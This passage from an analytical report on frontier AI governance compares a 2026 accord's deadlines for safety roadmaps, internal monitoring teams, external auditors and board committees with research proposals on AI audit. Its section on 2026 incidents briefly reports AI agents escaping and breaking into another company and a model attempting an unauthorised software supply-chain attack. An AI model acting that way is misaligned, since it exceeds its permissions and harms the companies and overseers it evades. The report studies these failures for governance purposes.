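| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | The first line of defence, which manages the risks it creates |
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | The second line or internal audit, depending on whom the team reports to |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The outside auditors that Schuett wanted to add to internal ones |
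| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 | The rules that auditors check |
| Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The board, which receives the auditors' findings |

This is the closest that American developers' written commitments have come to Schuett's proposal. But the proposal's central feature was independence from management, and a team that "monitors model safety" may not have it. The team could be the unit Schuett had in mind if it reports to the new board committee, but not if it reports to the head of research, because it then could not tell the board that the head of research is wrong.

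The deadlines likewise require each company to hire an external auditor but leave open most of the choices that Gomez and colleagues set out, such as how much the auditor may see. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also odd, since an auditor who starts on 31 December may have no minimum standards to check the company against for another month. The company will write those standards itself, so if they are weak, an auditor's finding that it followed them will show little.

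Each company will also hire its own auditor, an arrangement that Ziosi and colleagues found in early AI audits and considered a threat to independence. OpenAI's use of the embedded pilot to meet its commitments under the accord could also let one limited review count towards two different promises. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, a company that misses a deadline won't be breaking the law.

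Microsoft and Amazon have safety frameworks but are not signatories. Microsoft's absence particularly complicates a comparison with the research, because the company had the highest score for internal audit in SaferAI's study.

GovAI's part in the accord is hard to establish. Its researchers had argued for internal audit since 2022, but every large American company already has its accounts audited. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines, once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees how public companies report to investors. Officials with that background could have thought of auditors and board committees without reading a paper on AI.

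### Research and the 2026 incidents

OpenAI links its change of direction to its own failures. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the company's investigations of the Hugging Face breach and other misbehaviour by its models as evidence that the industry needs stronger standards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite its safety framework by mid-August, after the breach and after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had recently rushed its tests to meet a release date, but its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power required.

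The evidence that OpenAI had rushed comes from a New York Times investigation, which The Straits Times republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the agents escaped, two employees emailed top executives about security. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Schuett had proposed internal audit for a situation close to this one, as auditors could have taken the warning to the board. The executives set aside specific warnings from their own staff, which also suggests that a think tank's paper could have achieved little on its own.

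Research and incidents influenced each practice to different degrees. Research influenced safety cases the most, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind had put them in their frameworks before the breach and OpenAI had hired someone from the UK institute who knew the method. The breach is probably why OpenAI extended them to training runs so quickly. Researchers had also made the argument for embedded assessments, with METR warning in January 2025 that models could be dangerous before release, but the leaders made their pledges only after agents had escaped. The accord looks mostly like a political response to the incidents that uses familiar elements of corporate governance.

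The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded in the same period with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, which sets out its view of the challenges facing frontier developers. AISI cannot require developers to follow its advice. Eleven days later, it published an analysis of an incident of its own, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain. The incident gave AISI direct experience of how such failures happen, including to those who test for them.

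The incidents did less to get the more quantitative proposals adopted. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" risk-management standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. But OpenAI wrote the document to meet its duties in California and the EU, which include explaining how it takes account of such standards. There is no documented case of a leading developer setting a maximum yearly probability of harm and calculating from it how well its safeguards must work, as SaferAI recommends, or of one adopting Berkeley's 25-point limit on help with weapons. When an agent breaks into another company, executives can see that they need better security and more people monitoring agents, but the incident doesn't help them decide what probability of a much worse event to accept.
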